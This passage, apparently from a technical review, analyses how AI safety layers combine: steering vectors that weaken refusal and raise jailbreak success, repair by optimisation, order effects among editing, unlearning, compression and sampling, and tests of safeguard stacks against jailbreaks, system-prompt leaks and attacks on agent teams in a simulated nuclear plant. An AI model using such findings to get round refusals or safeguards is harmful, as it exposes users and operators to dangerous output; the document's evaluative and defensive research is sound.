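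Goyal and Daumé suggest that a jailbreak moves the activations of a harmful request towards those of harmless ones, so a vector that increases compliance with harmless requests also increases it for disguised harmful ones. Their evidence is a two-dimensional projection of the activations in one model, which illustrates the idea but does not test it. They found a similar pattern in a second task, where vectors that made models rely more on supplied documents preserved accuracy when there was no document but made the models easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

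### Repairing a vector by optimisation

Removing a known refusal direction fails if other directions matter as well. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore let an optimiser find the direction to remove. Their method, CAST, uses the same subtraction as before, but r̂ is now a learned direction. The optimiser looks for the r̂ that best preserves refusal of harmful requests, subject to two constraints:

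- On prompts about the steered behaviour, the KL divergence between the repaired and the original steered model must stay below a tolerance.
- On harmless prompts, refusal must not increase compared with the unsteered model.

The first constraint is a divergence budget, though one that applies to a set of training prompts and guarantees nothing about others. Counting refusals with a judge would give the optimiser no gradient to follow, so Li and Kasneci use the probabilities of words typical of refusals, such as "cannot". With p for the unsteered model, q for the steered one and R for the set of such words, the loss of refusal at each token is

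Σ p(s) · ln( p(s)/q(s) ), summed over the words s in R

They average this over the first four tokens of the answer. Each constraint's weight rises while the model violates the constraint and falls once the model satisfies it, so nobody has to balance the goals by hand. The training requests include plain harmful ones and versions with three simple attacks.

The test covered vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. It used seven settings: no attack, the three attacks from training and three automated attacks that the optimiser had not seen. At a steering strength of 1, the attack success rates were as follows, with the worst combination of behaviour and attack in brackets:

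| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vectors | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| CAST | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The repair carried over to the unseen attacks. For Qwen 14B at a strength of 1.5, the original vectors raised the attacks' success rates by 47.7, 21.2 and 12.1 points, while the repaired vectors changed them by +1.4, −0.3 and +2.4 points. With the repaired vectors, the success rate averaged over the three behaviours was at most 4.6 points above the unsteered rate for every model, strength and attack. Goyal and Daumé had warned that tuning a vector on jailbreaks might not protect against new ones, but it did protect against these three attacks.

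The repaired vectors mostly kept their intended effect, retaining on average 88% of it in Qwen 14B and slightly more than 100% in the other two models. On ordinary instructions, they raised false refusals by at most half a point over the original vectors. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, they raised false refusals by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the original vectors at strength 1 had lowered false refusals on XSTest by 2.4 to 5.6 points, and the repair undid most of that reduction. The component that made the model easier to attack also seems to have made it more willing to answer borderline harmless questions.

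Both constraints are necessary. For the corrigibility vector in Llama 3.1 8B, the optimiser without the second constraint raised false refusals by 13 points. With neither constraint, it raised them by 50 points, and the model refused so often that the intended behaviour disappeared.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part, and that removing one direction works better overall than removing two, four or eight. The first conclusion has good support in these models, but the second does not show how many directions refusal depends on. If length is ignored, subtracting one freely chosen direction can already produce any vector within 90 degrees of the original, and subtracting more directions can't produce any others. The differences between the variants must therefore come from the optimisation. CAST may be better understood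 as a search for a safer vector near the original one, and a developer has to repeat the search for each vector and model.

### The geometry of two vectors

Operators often want several changes at once. The pharmacy might want an assistant that is warm but less sycophantic, even though warmth and sycophancy tend to go together. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studies this pair and others, such as coordination with other AI systems and power-seeking, whose vectors have a correlation of 0.87.

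Two dimensions are enough to see the problem. Let u₁ be the direction for sycophancy and u₂ the direction for warmth, each of length 1, with cosine similarity c. Suppose the model shows each trait in proportion to how far its activation extends along that trait's direction. Adding a·u₁ + b·u₂ then changes the traits by

sycophancy: a + c·b

warmth: c·a + b

To reduce sycophancy by 1 and increase warmth by 1, a developer would naturally choose a = −1 and b = 1. Because of the overlap, each vector cancels part of the other's effect:

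| Cosine similarity | Actual change in sycophancy and warmth | Strengths needed for −1 and +1 | Total length of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 and +1.00 | −1.00 and 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.3 | −0.70 and +0.70 | −1.43 and 1.43 | 1.69 |
| 0.87 | −0.13 and +0.13 | −7.69 and 7.69 | 3.92 |

If the developer wants more of both traits, the overlap amplifies the change instead. At a cosine of 0.87, adding one unit of each vector increases each trait by 1.87 units, which can be far too much.

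In the experiment by Ogasawara and colleagues, the model preferred the sycophantic answer on 85.0% of the test questions and the warm answer on 61.5%. Subtracting the sycophancy vector reduced the preference for sycophantic answers to 46.0%, but it also reduced the preference for warm answers to 26.5%, less than half the original rate. Adding the warmth vector as well raised the latter only to 30.0%.

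The researchers call this interference, but the interaction effect on warmth is close to zero. The sycophancy vector alone lowered warmth by 35 points and the warmth vector alone raised it by 4.5, so adding the two effects predicts 31.0% for both vectors together. The measured figure was 30.0%. The loss of warmth was a side effect of the sycophancy vector, which a test of that vector alone would have revealed if it had measured warmth.

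Ogasawara and colleagues reduce the problem by changing coordinates so that each trait has its own axis. With their method, warmth reached 42% to 43% at the same level of sycophancy, still well below the original 61.5%. Moving along one of the new axes and converting back is the same as adding a multiple of that trait's original vector. The gain must therefore come from how far the method moves along each axis, and a developer might get a similar gain by adjusting the strengths of the two original vectors.

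### Why later network layers break additivity

Within one network layer, two steering vectors add up exactly, and their order makes no difference. The model's behaviour, however, depends on everything that later network layers do with the sum. Let g(h) be some measure of the output, such as the score of a refusing token, as a function of the activation h. For small vectors a and b, the interaction effect is approximately

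g(h + a + b) − g(h + a) − g(h + b) + g(h) ≈ aᵀHb

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of g, which describes how strongly it curves. If all later computation were linear, H would be zero and no two vectors would ever interact, whatever the angle between them. Since it isn't linear, even perpendicular vectors can interact.

Normalisation is a simple example. Many network layers first rescale the activation to a standard length. Suppose the activation has length 10, and a developer adds a steering vector of length 10 perpendicular to it. After rescaling to length 1, the activation's component along the steering vector is 0.71. If the developer adds a second vector of length 10, perpendicular to both, that component falls to 0.58. The second vector has weakened the first by 18%, although their cosine similarity is zero. If both steering vectors have length 1 instead, the loss is only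 about 0.5%. Interactions therefore grow with steering strength, and overlapping vectors can require very strong steering, as the table above shows. For similar reasons, the steering strength alone could not determine the logit shift in the divergence account.

*ORBIT* (2026) avoids the change in length by rotating the activation within a subspace that the traits share. Other sources of curvature remain, such as the attention mechanism and the final conversion of scores into probabilities.

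### Experiments with several vectors

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) made the first systematic attempt to combine steering vectors, in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They merged vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B into a single vector, using eight ways of adding or averaging them. Only myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, still changed substantially in the intended direction, and some combinations moved a behaviour in the opposite direction.

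Van der Weij and colleagues then applied each vector at a different layer, from the 11th to the 15th. Myopia and wealth-seeking now responded about as well as they had to individual steering. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded more weakly and erratically, and political sycophancy had barely responded even when steered individually. Spreading the vectors across layers avoids one large change at a single layer, but, as the researchers point out, each later vector acts on activations that earlier ones have already changed.

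Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. In four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, they combined a vector that changes the language of the answer with either one that suppresses refusal or one that shortens the answer. They applied each vector at a layer where it had worked well alone. The language and refusal vectors worked together in all four models, and on average they did better than a prompt asking for both changes. Prompting is a weak baseline here, because these models often refuse even when the prompt tells them not to. The combination of language and length vectors did worse than prompting.

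The language and refusal vectors were almost perpendicular, while the language and brevity vectors overlapped slightly in later layers. Kang and colleagues see this as preliminary support for the idea that vectors must be nearly perpendicular to combine well, though they note exceptions. In Qwen 32B, adding the refusal-suppressing vector harmed performance only in German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with it. But the researchers measured overlap as the cosine between two vectors at the same layer, even though they applied the language vector much earlier than the other. The layers in between transform the language vector before the second vector is added.

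Other researchers train their interventions to be compatible. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, give each trait its own set of directions, perpendicular to those of the other traits, plus a set that all traits share. A small network decides how strongly to use each direction for a given activation. In one test they steered Llama 3 8B towards following instructions better while still refusing harmful requests:

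| Method | Instruction-following (win rate) | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.12 | 0.491 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.27 | 0.521 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.29 | 0.493 |
| Inference-time intervention | 0.23 | 0.280 |
| MAT-STEER | 0.14 | 0.420 |
| Method of Jiang and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.529 |

MAT-STEER also pushes its vectors towards being perpendicular, but it still reduced refusal. The method of Jiang and colleagues has the best scores, but its advantage in refusal over putting examples in the prompt is smaller than the margin of error. It also needs training data for every trait and new training whenever a trait is added.

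The overall evidence is mixed. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares ways of adapting language models, using criteria that include whether several adaptations can be combined without harmful interactions. It gives all three families of steering methods a zero on this criterion, which means the evidence is mixed, scarce or task-dependent.

### Steering combined with prompts

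A deployed steering vector nearly always acts together with a prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a simple rule for the combination. They suppose that a model holds something like a belief about which persona it should adopt. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for a persona, while a steering vector changes how likely the persona was to begin with. In Bayesian inference these two contributions add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

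log-odds of the behaviour = starting value + effect of the vector + effect of the examples

The second term is proportional to the steering strength, and the third grows more slowly than the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues tested the rule on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 examples of undesirable personas, such as a psychopathic one. They fitted it at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's probabilities at others. The predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98.

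A sum in log-odds can produce a large interaction in probabilities. Suppose a behaviour has log-odds of −6, and a vector and a set of examples each add 3:

| Set-up | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −6 | 0.2% |
| Vector only | −3 | 4.7% |
| Examples only | −3 | 4.7% |
| Both | 0 | 50% |

Each intervention alone adds fewer than 5 percentage points, but together they add about 50. A provider that summed the separate percentage-point increases would greatly underestimate the combined effect. Multiplying odds, the third scale that Walter and Belo considered, would predict it exactly.

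The same arithmetic fits the extreme case in Qwen 14B. In Li and colleagues' experiments, steering never raised attack success by more than 57 points, so the attack that reached 80% with steering must have succeeded at least 23% of the time without it. If its success rate without steering was 23%, adding percentage points predicts 61% for the combination, while adding log-odds predicts 84%, much closer to the actual 80%.

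The choice of scale also accounts for some of the hidden damage that Goyal and Daumé found. In Llama 3.1 8B, one method raised the rate of harmful answers from 3% to 13% on plain requests and from 45% to 75% under jailbreaks. The increase under jailbreaks is three times as large in percentage points, but the odds rose 4.8-fold on plain requests and 3.7-fold under jailbreaks. A small rise on plain requests can therefore be a sign of a large one under jailbreaks. This isn't always so, because Gemma's safety improved on plain requests and fell under jailbreaks, and those changes go in opposite directions on any scale.

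Bigelow and colleagues varied the examples in the conversation rather than the system prompt, and they mostly measured yes-or-no answers. Their rule is a reasonable first guess for how a system prompt and a steering vector combine, but the pharmacy would have to test it on its own prompt and vector.

A prompt may also make the vector unnecessary. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including ordinary prompts, on two Gemma 2 models and measured side effects on language quality, ability and safety. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than the better of two prompting methods without causing larger side effects overall. For 11 of 13 methods on the smaller model, steering made answers drift further from the instruction when requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than when they were in English. A provider that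 tests its vector only in English would probably underestimate the side effects in other languages.

### Cosine similarity as a warning sign

Calculating a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction takes a few hundred prompts and no attacks. A clearly negative value is a good reason to reject or repair the vector before spending money on further tests. Those tests are still worth running when the value is near zero, because vectors perpendicular to a refusal direction weakened safety in experiments by Li and colleagues and by Goyal and Daumé.

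The cosine also doesn't give the size of the effect. Based on the lines Li and colleagues fitted for the first attack, lowering the cosine from 0 to −0.1 adds about 4 percentage points of attack success per unit of steering strength in Llama 2 7B, and 19 points in Qwen 32B. They attribute the difference to larger models being more sensitive, but part of it could also come from the length of the vectors, which the cosine doesn't measure. A developer would need to measure the effects of several vectors on a particular model before using the cosine of a new one to estimate its effect.

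Assuming a straight-line relation can get even the direction of the effect wrong. Li and Kasneci found that steering Llama 3.1 8B either way weakened refusal, whereas a straight line implies that if one way weakens it, the other strengthens it. Under one automated attack, the original vectors raised attack success by 29.9 points at a strength of 1.5 and by 23.6 points at −1.5. The slope used in the earlier study subtracts one increase from the other, which would give only 2.1 points per unit here. A regression on such slopes would classify these vectors as nearly harmless.

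A cosine similarity measured for one steering vector may not hold for other vectors that steer the same behaviour. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviour from the same questions but with differently worded prompts. The vectors steered about equally well, yet the cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Two teams could therefore build equally effective sycophancy vectors that overlap with the refusal direction to very different degrees, and a safety result for one would not carry over to the other.

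## Experiments on order of application

A developer who combines two interventions may also have to decide which to apply first. The order makes no difference for some pairs. Two steering vectors added at the same network layer give the same sum in either order, and two classifiers that can each block an answer let through the same answers regardless of which runs first. Other pairs behave quite differently when the order is reversed.

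### Filtering and selecting

Suppose a system writes four drafts, each with an independent 10% chance of being unsafe. A reward model ranks the drafts by a quality unrelated to safety, and a filter blocks every unsafe draft and no safe one. The system never serves an unsafe answer, whether it filters before or after selecting the best draft. But if it selects first, it refuses one request in ten. If it filters first, it refuses only when all four drafts are unsafe, which happens once in 10,000 requests.

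The gap depends on what the reward model prefers, and an imperfect filter lets some unsafe answers through in both orders:

| Filter | Reward model | Requests refused, selecting first | Requests refused, filtering first | Unsafe answers per request, selecting first | Unsafe answers per request, filtering first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | unrelated to safety | 10% | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | always prefers unsafe answers | 34.4% | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
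| Perfect | always prefers safe answers | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| Misses 10% of unsafe answers | unrelated to safety | 9% | 0.007% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Misses 10% of unsafe answers | always prefers unsafe answers | 31.0% | 0.007% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

In the last row, filtering first gives users more unsafe answers per request, because the filter has up to four chances to make a mistake. But selecting first serves far fewer answers, and a larger share of them are unsafe (5.0%, compared with 3.9% for filtering first). Which order looks safer therefore depends on whether the provider counts unsafe answers per request or per answer served.

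The large difference in refusals depends on the drafts being independent. If one request in ten made all four drafts unsafe and the others made none unsafe, both orders would refuse 10% of requests. Real requests probably fall between these two cases.

Filtering first also means checking four drafts instead of one. Checking the drafts from highest reward to lowest and serving the first that passes gives the same result, usually with fewer checks. With the perfect filter and independent drafts, this takes 1.1 checks on average.

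The divergence bounds from the pharmacy account cannot help a developer choose between the two orders, because the same factor-of-four limit applies in both to every answer except the refusal.

### Measuring order effects

The largest study of order concerns changes to a model's weights. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of three kinds of intervention, mainly on Llama 3 8B:

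- Knowledge editing changes the model's answers to particular factual questions. The editors were ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights) and MEMIT (which adjusts the weights involved in recalling specific facts).
- Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge. Gradient ascent trains the model to make dangerous text less likely, gradient difference also trains it to preserve ordinary text, and RMU disrupts the model's activations on dangerous topics.
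- Compression makes the model cheaper to run. Wanda and SparseGPT set some of the weights to zero, while GPTQ and AWQ store each weight in fewer bits.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues define two measures. Let κ be a score between 0 and 1 for whatever the developer wants to preserve, such as the success of the edits. For interventions A and B at fixed settings,

order-free error = 1 − max( κ(A then B), κ(B then A) )

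order sensitivity = | κ(A then B) − κ(B then A) |

Order-free error measures how far the better order falls short of a perfect score, and order sensitivity measures how much the score depends on the order. To cover a range of settings, such as several levels of compression, the researchers plot a curve of scores for each order. Order-free error is then the area above the higher curve, and order sensitivity is the area between the two curves.

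The printed equation for order-free error takes the minimum of the scores from the two orders, but the text and results use the maximum. For example, edit success was 0.70 when MEMIT was applied before Wanda and 0.95 when it was applied after, and the reported order-free error is 0.05 (1 − 0.95). The reported order sensitivity is 0.24 rather than 0.25 because it was calculated before rounding.

Low order sensitivity does not show that a combination works, because both orders may fail. Fine-tuned edits combined with gradient ascent have an order sensitivity of only 0.07, but their order-free error is 0.93. Low order sensitivity also does not imply a small interaction effect, since two layers can weaken each other equally in both orders.

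### Results for edited and compressed models

Compression weakened edits, often severely. Edits made by fine-tuning had a success score of 0.99 in the uncompressed model. The score fell to 0.64 when the researchers removed 45% of the weights with SparseGPT after editing, but was 0.96 when they pruned before editing.

The better order depended on the compression method. At 4 bits per weight, edit success was:

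| Editor | No compression | Edit, then GPTQ | GPTQ, then edit | Edit, then AWQ | AWQ, then edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Editing before GPTQ worked better than editing after it for all three editors, at both 3 and 4 bits. With AWQ, editing afterwards worked better for fine-tuning and LoRA, and the order hardly mattered for MEMIT. A developer who learned the right order with one of these quantization methods could easily get it wrong after switching to the other.

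In the "compress, then edit" experiments, Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed the models again after editing, because most compressed models have to be decompressed before they can be edited. This order therefore includes an extra compression step, so the comparison doesn't test order alone.

Unlearning also worked less well when the model was quantized first. The original model scored 58% on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. Applying RMU and then GPTQ at 4 bits reduced accuracy to 27%. In the reverse order, accuracy fell only to 45%, so the model kept most of the dangerous knowledge that the test measures.

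Choosing by a general benchmark would have led the developer to the wrong order. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 53% in the order that worked and 58% in the order that failed. For MEMIT and Wanda, MMLU was about 59% in both orders, even though edit success differed by 0.24. Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that general scores are a poor guide to whether interventions combine well. The steering experiments support this, since several models' knowledge scores barely changed while their refusal of harmful requests changed a lot.

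Sometimes neither order is satisfactory. Applying LoRA edits and then gradient difference gave a WMDP accuracy of 30% but an edit success of only 0.44. When unlearning came first, every edit succeeded, but editing raised WMDP accuracy from 26% to 54%, so a routine update of unrelated facts almost completely undid a safety intervention. Fine-tuning and MEMIT did much less damage when applied after gradient difference, leaving accuracy at 29% and 28%. RMU combined well with all three editors in both orders.

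### How far the results generalise

The 0.24 gap between the two orders of MEMIT and Wanda may be specific to one configuration, in which Wanda removed 25% of the weights. At 35%, the two orders scored 0.85 and 0.86, although heavier pruning should do more damage. Order sensitivity was also 0.00 in Mistral 7B, 0.01 in Yi 1.5 9B, and about 0.05 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied RMU after MEMIT and Wanda in the original Llama model, edit success was 99.5%, which is hard to explain if pruning had destroyed a quarter of the edits.

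Their advice for combining all three kinds of intervention is also shaky. They recommend compressing early, unlearning next and editing last. But in their tests with MEMIT, RMU and Wanda, editing first preserved the edits better on average:

| Position of editing | Edit success, original Llama 3 8B | Edit success, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99.5% and 99.5% | 94.6% and 91.5% |
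| Middle | 95.9% and 94.7% | 99.1% and 74.8% |
| Last | 99.2% and 93.0% | 86.7% and 86.0% |

Each cell shows the results for both orders of the other two interventions. Elsewhere the paper recommends unlearning before compression, which matches its results for pairs better. The evidence that order can matter is strong, but a rule about the best order for a new model would need much more support.

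### What carries over to layers that act during generation

All three kinds of method that Kolbeinsson and colleagues use change the model's weights before users send any requests, although the researchers call them "test-time interventions". Each method takes a model and returns a model, so developers can apply them in any order. With layers that act during generation, developers can choose the order only among those at the same stage, such as two operations on the token probabilities or two on finished drafts. A system prompt has to come before the forward pass, and an output classifier can run only after there is output.

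The recommendations about GPTQ and AWQ therefore don't show whether a watermark should come before or after a filter. The two measures still apply, since they require only a score and a test of each order. The warning about general benchmarks also applies. A provider comparing two orders of filtering and selection should measure refusals and unsafe answers, because a knowledge test might not detect the difference.

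Order can also refer to when developers tune each layer. An editor that works on a compressed model calculates its changes from the compressed weights. A developer can derive a steering vector with or without the final system prompt in place, or set a classifier's threshold before or after adding a watermark. The layers run in the same sequence whichever order the developers choose for tuning, but their settings may differ. In the pharmacy account, the developers measured the filter's acceptance rate before they introduced best-of-four, so the figure could become wrong.

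Tuning each layer under the conditions in which it will operate is a sensible precaution. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) applies this to combined steering vectors. It adjusts the steering to the context with gates, each trained on the same kind of activations it will receive in use. The paper presents this as an alternative to vectors of constant strength, which do not combine reliably across settings.

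### AI Steerability 360

Testing such combinations requires software that can run different kinds of layers together. The IBM toolkit from Miehling and colleagues divides interventions, which it calls controls, into four groups:

| Control | What it changes | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | the prompt | p_θ(σ(x)) | adding worked examples |
| Structural | the weights or architecture | p_θ′(x) | fine-tuning |
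| State | activations or attention | p_θ^h(x) | a steering vector |
| Output | the decoding process | d(p_θ)(x) | reward-guided search |

Here θ′ stands for the changed weights, h for the code that modifies the network's internal state, and d for the function that alters decoding. A "steering pipeline" combines several controls so that the user can run them as a single model. Before the first request, the pipeline does any training the controls need, such as computing a steering vector. A separate benchmarking tool runs several pipelines on the same task, repeats each generation to average out chance, and can vary a control's strength.

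The toolkit's published test of a combination, the TruthfulQA experiment described earlier, paired an attention method, PASTA, with a reward-guided search, DeAL. It provides little evidence about order, because PASTA acts inside the forward pass and DeAL uses the resulting probabilities. Miehling and colleagues mention the order of composition as something their toolkit could help researchers study, but report no experiment on it. They also note that earlier work on combining steering methods deals almost entirely with activation steering.

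### Temperature and truncation

The clearest measurements of how order matters during generation concern two common settings, temperature and truncation. Temperature divides all the logits by a number T, so a value above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p, for example, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set share, such as 90%. Among widely used inference programs, vLLM, SGLang and Hugging Face's library apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp truncates first.

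Suppose one sensible word has a probability of 90% and 1,000 nonsensical ones have 0.01% each. If the software truncates first with top-p at 90%, only the sensible word remains, and applying temperature afterwards cannot restore the others. If it first applies a temperature of 2, the sensible word's probability falls to 8.7%. Top-p then keeps 891 of the nonsensical words to reach 90%, and the software picks the sensible word less than 10% of the time.

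Real models show the same pattern. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens that each truncation rule kept when temperature was applied before truncation. As they raised the temperature from 1 to 2, the median for top-p rose from 2 tokens to about 90,000. The median for min-p, which keeps tokens with at least a given fraction of the top token's probability, rose from 1 to 14.

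The next experiment reversed the order in four models, applying truncation before temperature. A language model scored samples of long fiction from 1 to 10. With temperature first, the scores for min-p and two other adaptive rules fell to between 1.1 and 1.2 at a temperature of 3. With truncation first, they stayed between 4.1 and 4.6, as high as at a temperature of 1. Putting truncation first helped top-p only partly on this test, because top-p sometimes keeps many unlikely tokens even at a temperature of 1.

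The effect of order also appears without a judge, on long structured tasks that software scores by fixed rules. At a temperature of 1.5, top-p at 95% scored 1% with temperature applied first and 25% with truncation applied first. At a temperature of 2, min-p scored 15% with temperature first and 25% with truncation first.

The order seems to matter little at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, applied temperature before and after top-p and min-p truncation in seven models, using school mathematics problems and harder multiple-choice questions. Reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so any difference there must be chance. With only 50 questions per task, a difference of a few points at 0.7 could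 easily be chance as well.

Some truncation rules keep the same tokens whether they are applied before or after temperature. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and temperature doesn't change their ranking. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest one. Temperature scales the distances and the standard deviation by the same factor, so top-nσ also keeps the same tokens. A developer who wants varied drafts for best-of-n at a high temperature could use top-nσ without worrying about the order.

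Neither study measured safety, but a simple calculation shows how the order could affect refusals. In the pharmacy account's example, a model's reply to a harmful request begins with a complying token 1% of the time and a refusing one otherwise. When applied before temperature, top-p at 95% removes the complying token. Applying a temperature of 2 first raises the token's probability to 9.1%, so top-p keeps it. At a temperature of 1.5, top-p removes the token in either order.

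### Watermarks among the other settings

A biased watermark can also be applied before or after temperature. A bias of δ added to the logits before temperature has the same effect as a bias of δ/T added afterwards, because temperature divides the bias along with the logits. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026), on models that can fill in the words of a text out of order, uses this relation to set the strength of its watermark. With the pharmacy's bias of 2 and a temperature of 0.5, the effective bias is 4 if the watermark comes first and 2 if temperature does. Over 200 tokens, the limit on the watermark's max divergence from the model at that temperature is 800 in the first case and 400 in the second.

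Truncation can interact with a watermark even at a temperature of 1. In the same example, a watermark that favoured only the complying token raised its probability to 6.9%. That left the refusing token at 93.1%, so top-p at 95% keeps both tokens if it acts after the watermark. If top-p acts first, it removes the complying token, and the model begins with a refusal every time instead of 93.1% of the time.

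Few published experiments measure the effect of order among layers that act during generation, and those by Roush and colleagues and by La Rosa measure quality and accuracy. Testing the same two orders on harmful and borderline requests would take little compute. Roush and colleagues recommend that benchmark results state the full sampling configuration, including its order. Safety results should also state this, because a developer who moves a model from llama.cpp to vLLM can reverse the order of temperature and truncation without changing any setting's value.

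## Tests of whole safeguard stacks

Most of the experiments described so far combined two interventions. A deployed product may run ten safeguards or more, and its provider needs to know how well they work together and which ones are worth keeping. The usual method is to switch safeguards on and off while keeping the model, test requests and scoring the same.

### The on-off design

A stack of k safeguards that can each be on or off has 2^k configurations. Each configuration has its own attack success rate, which a tester generally cannot work out from the others. For five safeguards, the 32 rates contain the same information as one starting rate, 5 separate effects, 10 interactions between pairs, 10 among groups of three, 5 among groups of four, and 1 among all five. A tester who measures fewer than 32 configurations has to assume that some interactions are zero. Sixteen well-chosen configurations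 are enough to estimate the 5 separate effects and the 10 pair interactions if all larger interactions are negligible.

The full test uses data efficiently because every request helps estimate every safeguard's average effect. If a tester divides 3,200 harmful requests among 32 configurations, each safeguard is on for 1,600 requests and off for the other 1,600. With attack success near 10%, the margin of error for a safeguard's average effect is about 2 percentage points. But each configuration gets only 100 requests, so the margin for its own attack success rate is about 6 points.

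A common shortcut is to test the complete stack and then remove one safeguard at a time, which takes only six configurations for five safeguards. This measures what each safeguard adds to the other four. But if two safeguards block the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless. A provider who then removed both could lose a lot of protection. Testing each safeguard alone has the opposite problem, because it credits both with the same blocked attacks.

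### Overlapping controls

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tried to find out which control stops which kind of attack. The targets were four small programs that imitate an application built on a language model. One had no controls. Another had a filter that refuses requests containing known jailbreak phrases. A third had budget controls, which limit the length of answers, the choice of model and the number of requests per second. The last had all of these, plus authentication for the application's tools and a filter that removes passwords and personal data. A scanner sent the same 17 probes to each program in several variants and counted the vulnerable responses:

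| Threat | No controls | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leak of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The refusal filter alone removed 15 of the 40 vulnerable responses, and the budget controls alone removed 34. These add up to more than 40 because both removed all the jailbreaks and system prompt leaks. Taking the refusal filter out of the full stack would therefore probably have changed nothing in this test.

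Maiorano had expected the data filter to stop the disclosure of sensitive information. Instead, the budget controls' limit on requests per second stopped it by accident, by interrupting the scanner's sequence of requests before the step that reveals the information. The limit may have stopped the jailbreaks in the same way. The budget controls therefore deserve less credit than the table suggests, since the result depends on how fast the scanner sends requests. The test also can't show whether the data filter works, because the only program that had it also had the budget controls.

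All ten repetitions gave identical counts, which is unsurprising for simple programs with fixed responses. Safeguards around a real language model give noisier results.

### Guardrails in a simulated control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguards in a simulated nuclear power plant. AI agents, all running on the same language model, operate the plant as a team while an attacker sends them messages over up to ten turns. An attack succeeds if the plant loses a critical safety function, such as removing heat from the core. The simulator determines this from the plant's state, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

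The experiment had three switches. The plant was either in normal operation or had a small coolant leak. Ten guardrails, such as a check on who sent a message and a rule that two agents must agree on major actions, were either all off or all on. A safety advisor, an additional agent that reviews decisions, was either absent or present. Lee and colleagues ran 72 attack sessions in each of the eight configurations for GPT-5.4-mini and again for Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the attack success rates without and with the guardrails, and the change in percentage points with a 95% margin of error calculated from the sample sizes:

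| Plant | Advisor | GPT-5.4-mini, off and on | Change | Claude Haiku 4.5, off and on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | absent | 26.4% and 20.8% | −5.6 ± 14 | 38.2% and 33.3% | −4.9 ± 16 |
| Normal | present | 18.1% and 1.4% | −16.7 ± 9 | 33.3% and 43.1% | +9.8 ± 16 |
| Leak | absent | 23.6% and 29.2% | +5.6 ± 14 | 40.8% and 44.4% | +3.6 ± 16 |
| Leak | present | 40.3% and 29.2% | −11.1 ± 15 | 33.3% and 33.3% | 0.0 ± 15 |

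In normal operation with an advisor, the guardrails cut attack success by 16.7 points for GPT and raised it by 9.8 points for Claude. Lee and colleagues conclude that the same safeguards can help one model and hurt another, but the rise for Claude could easily be chance. Of the eight changes, only the fall for GPT clearly differs from zero. The true margins of error are probably wider than those in the table, because the 72 sessions in each configuration came from running 36 attack plans twice each.

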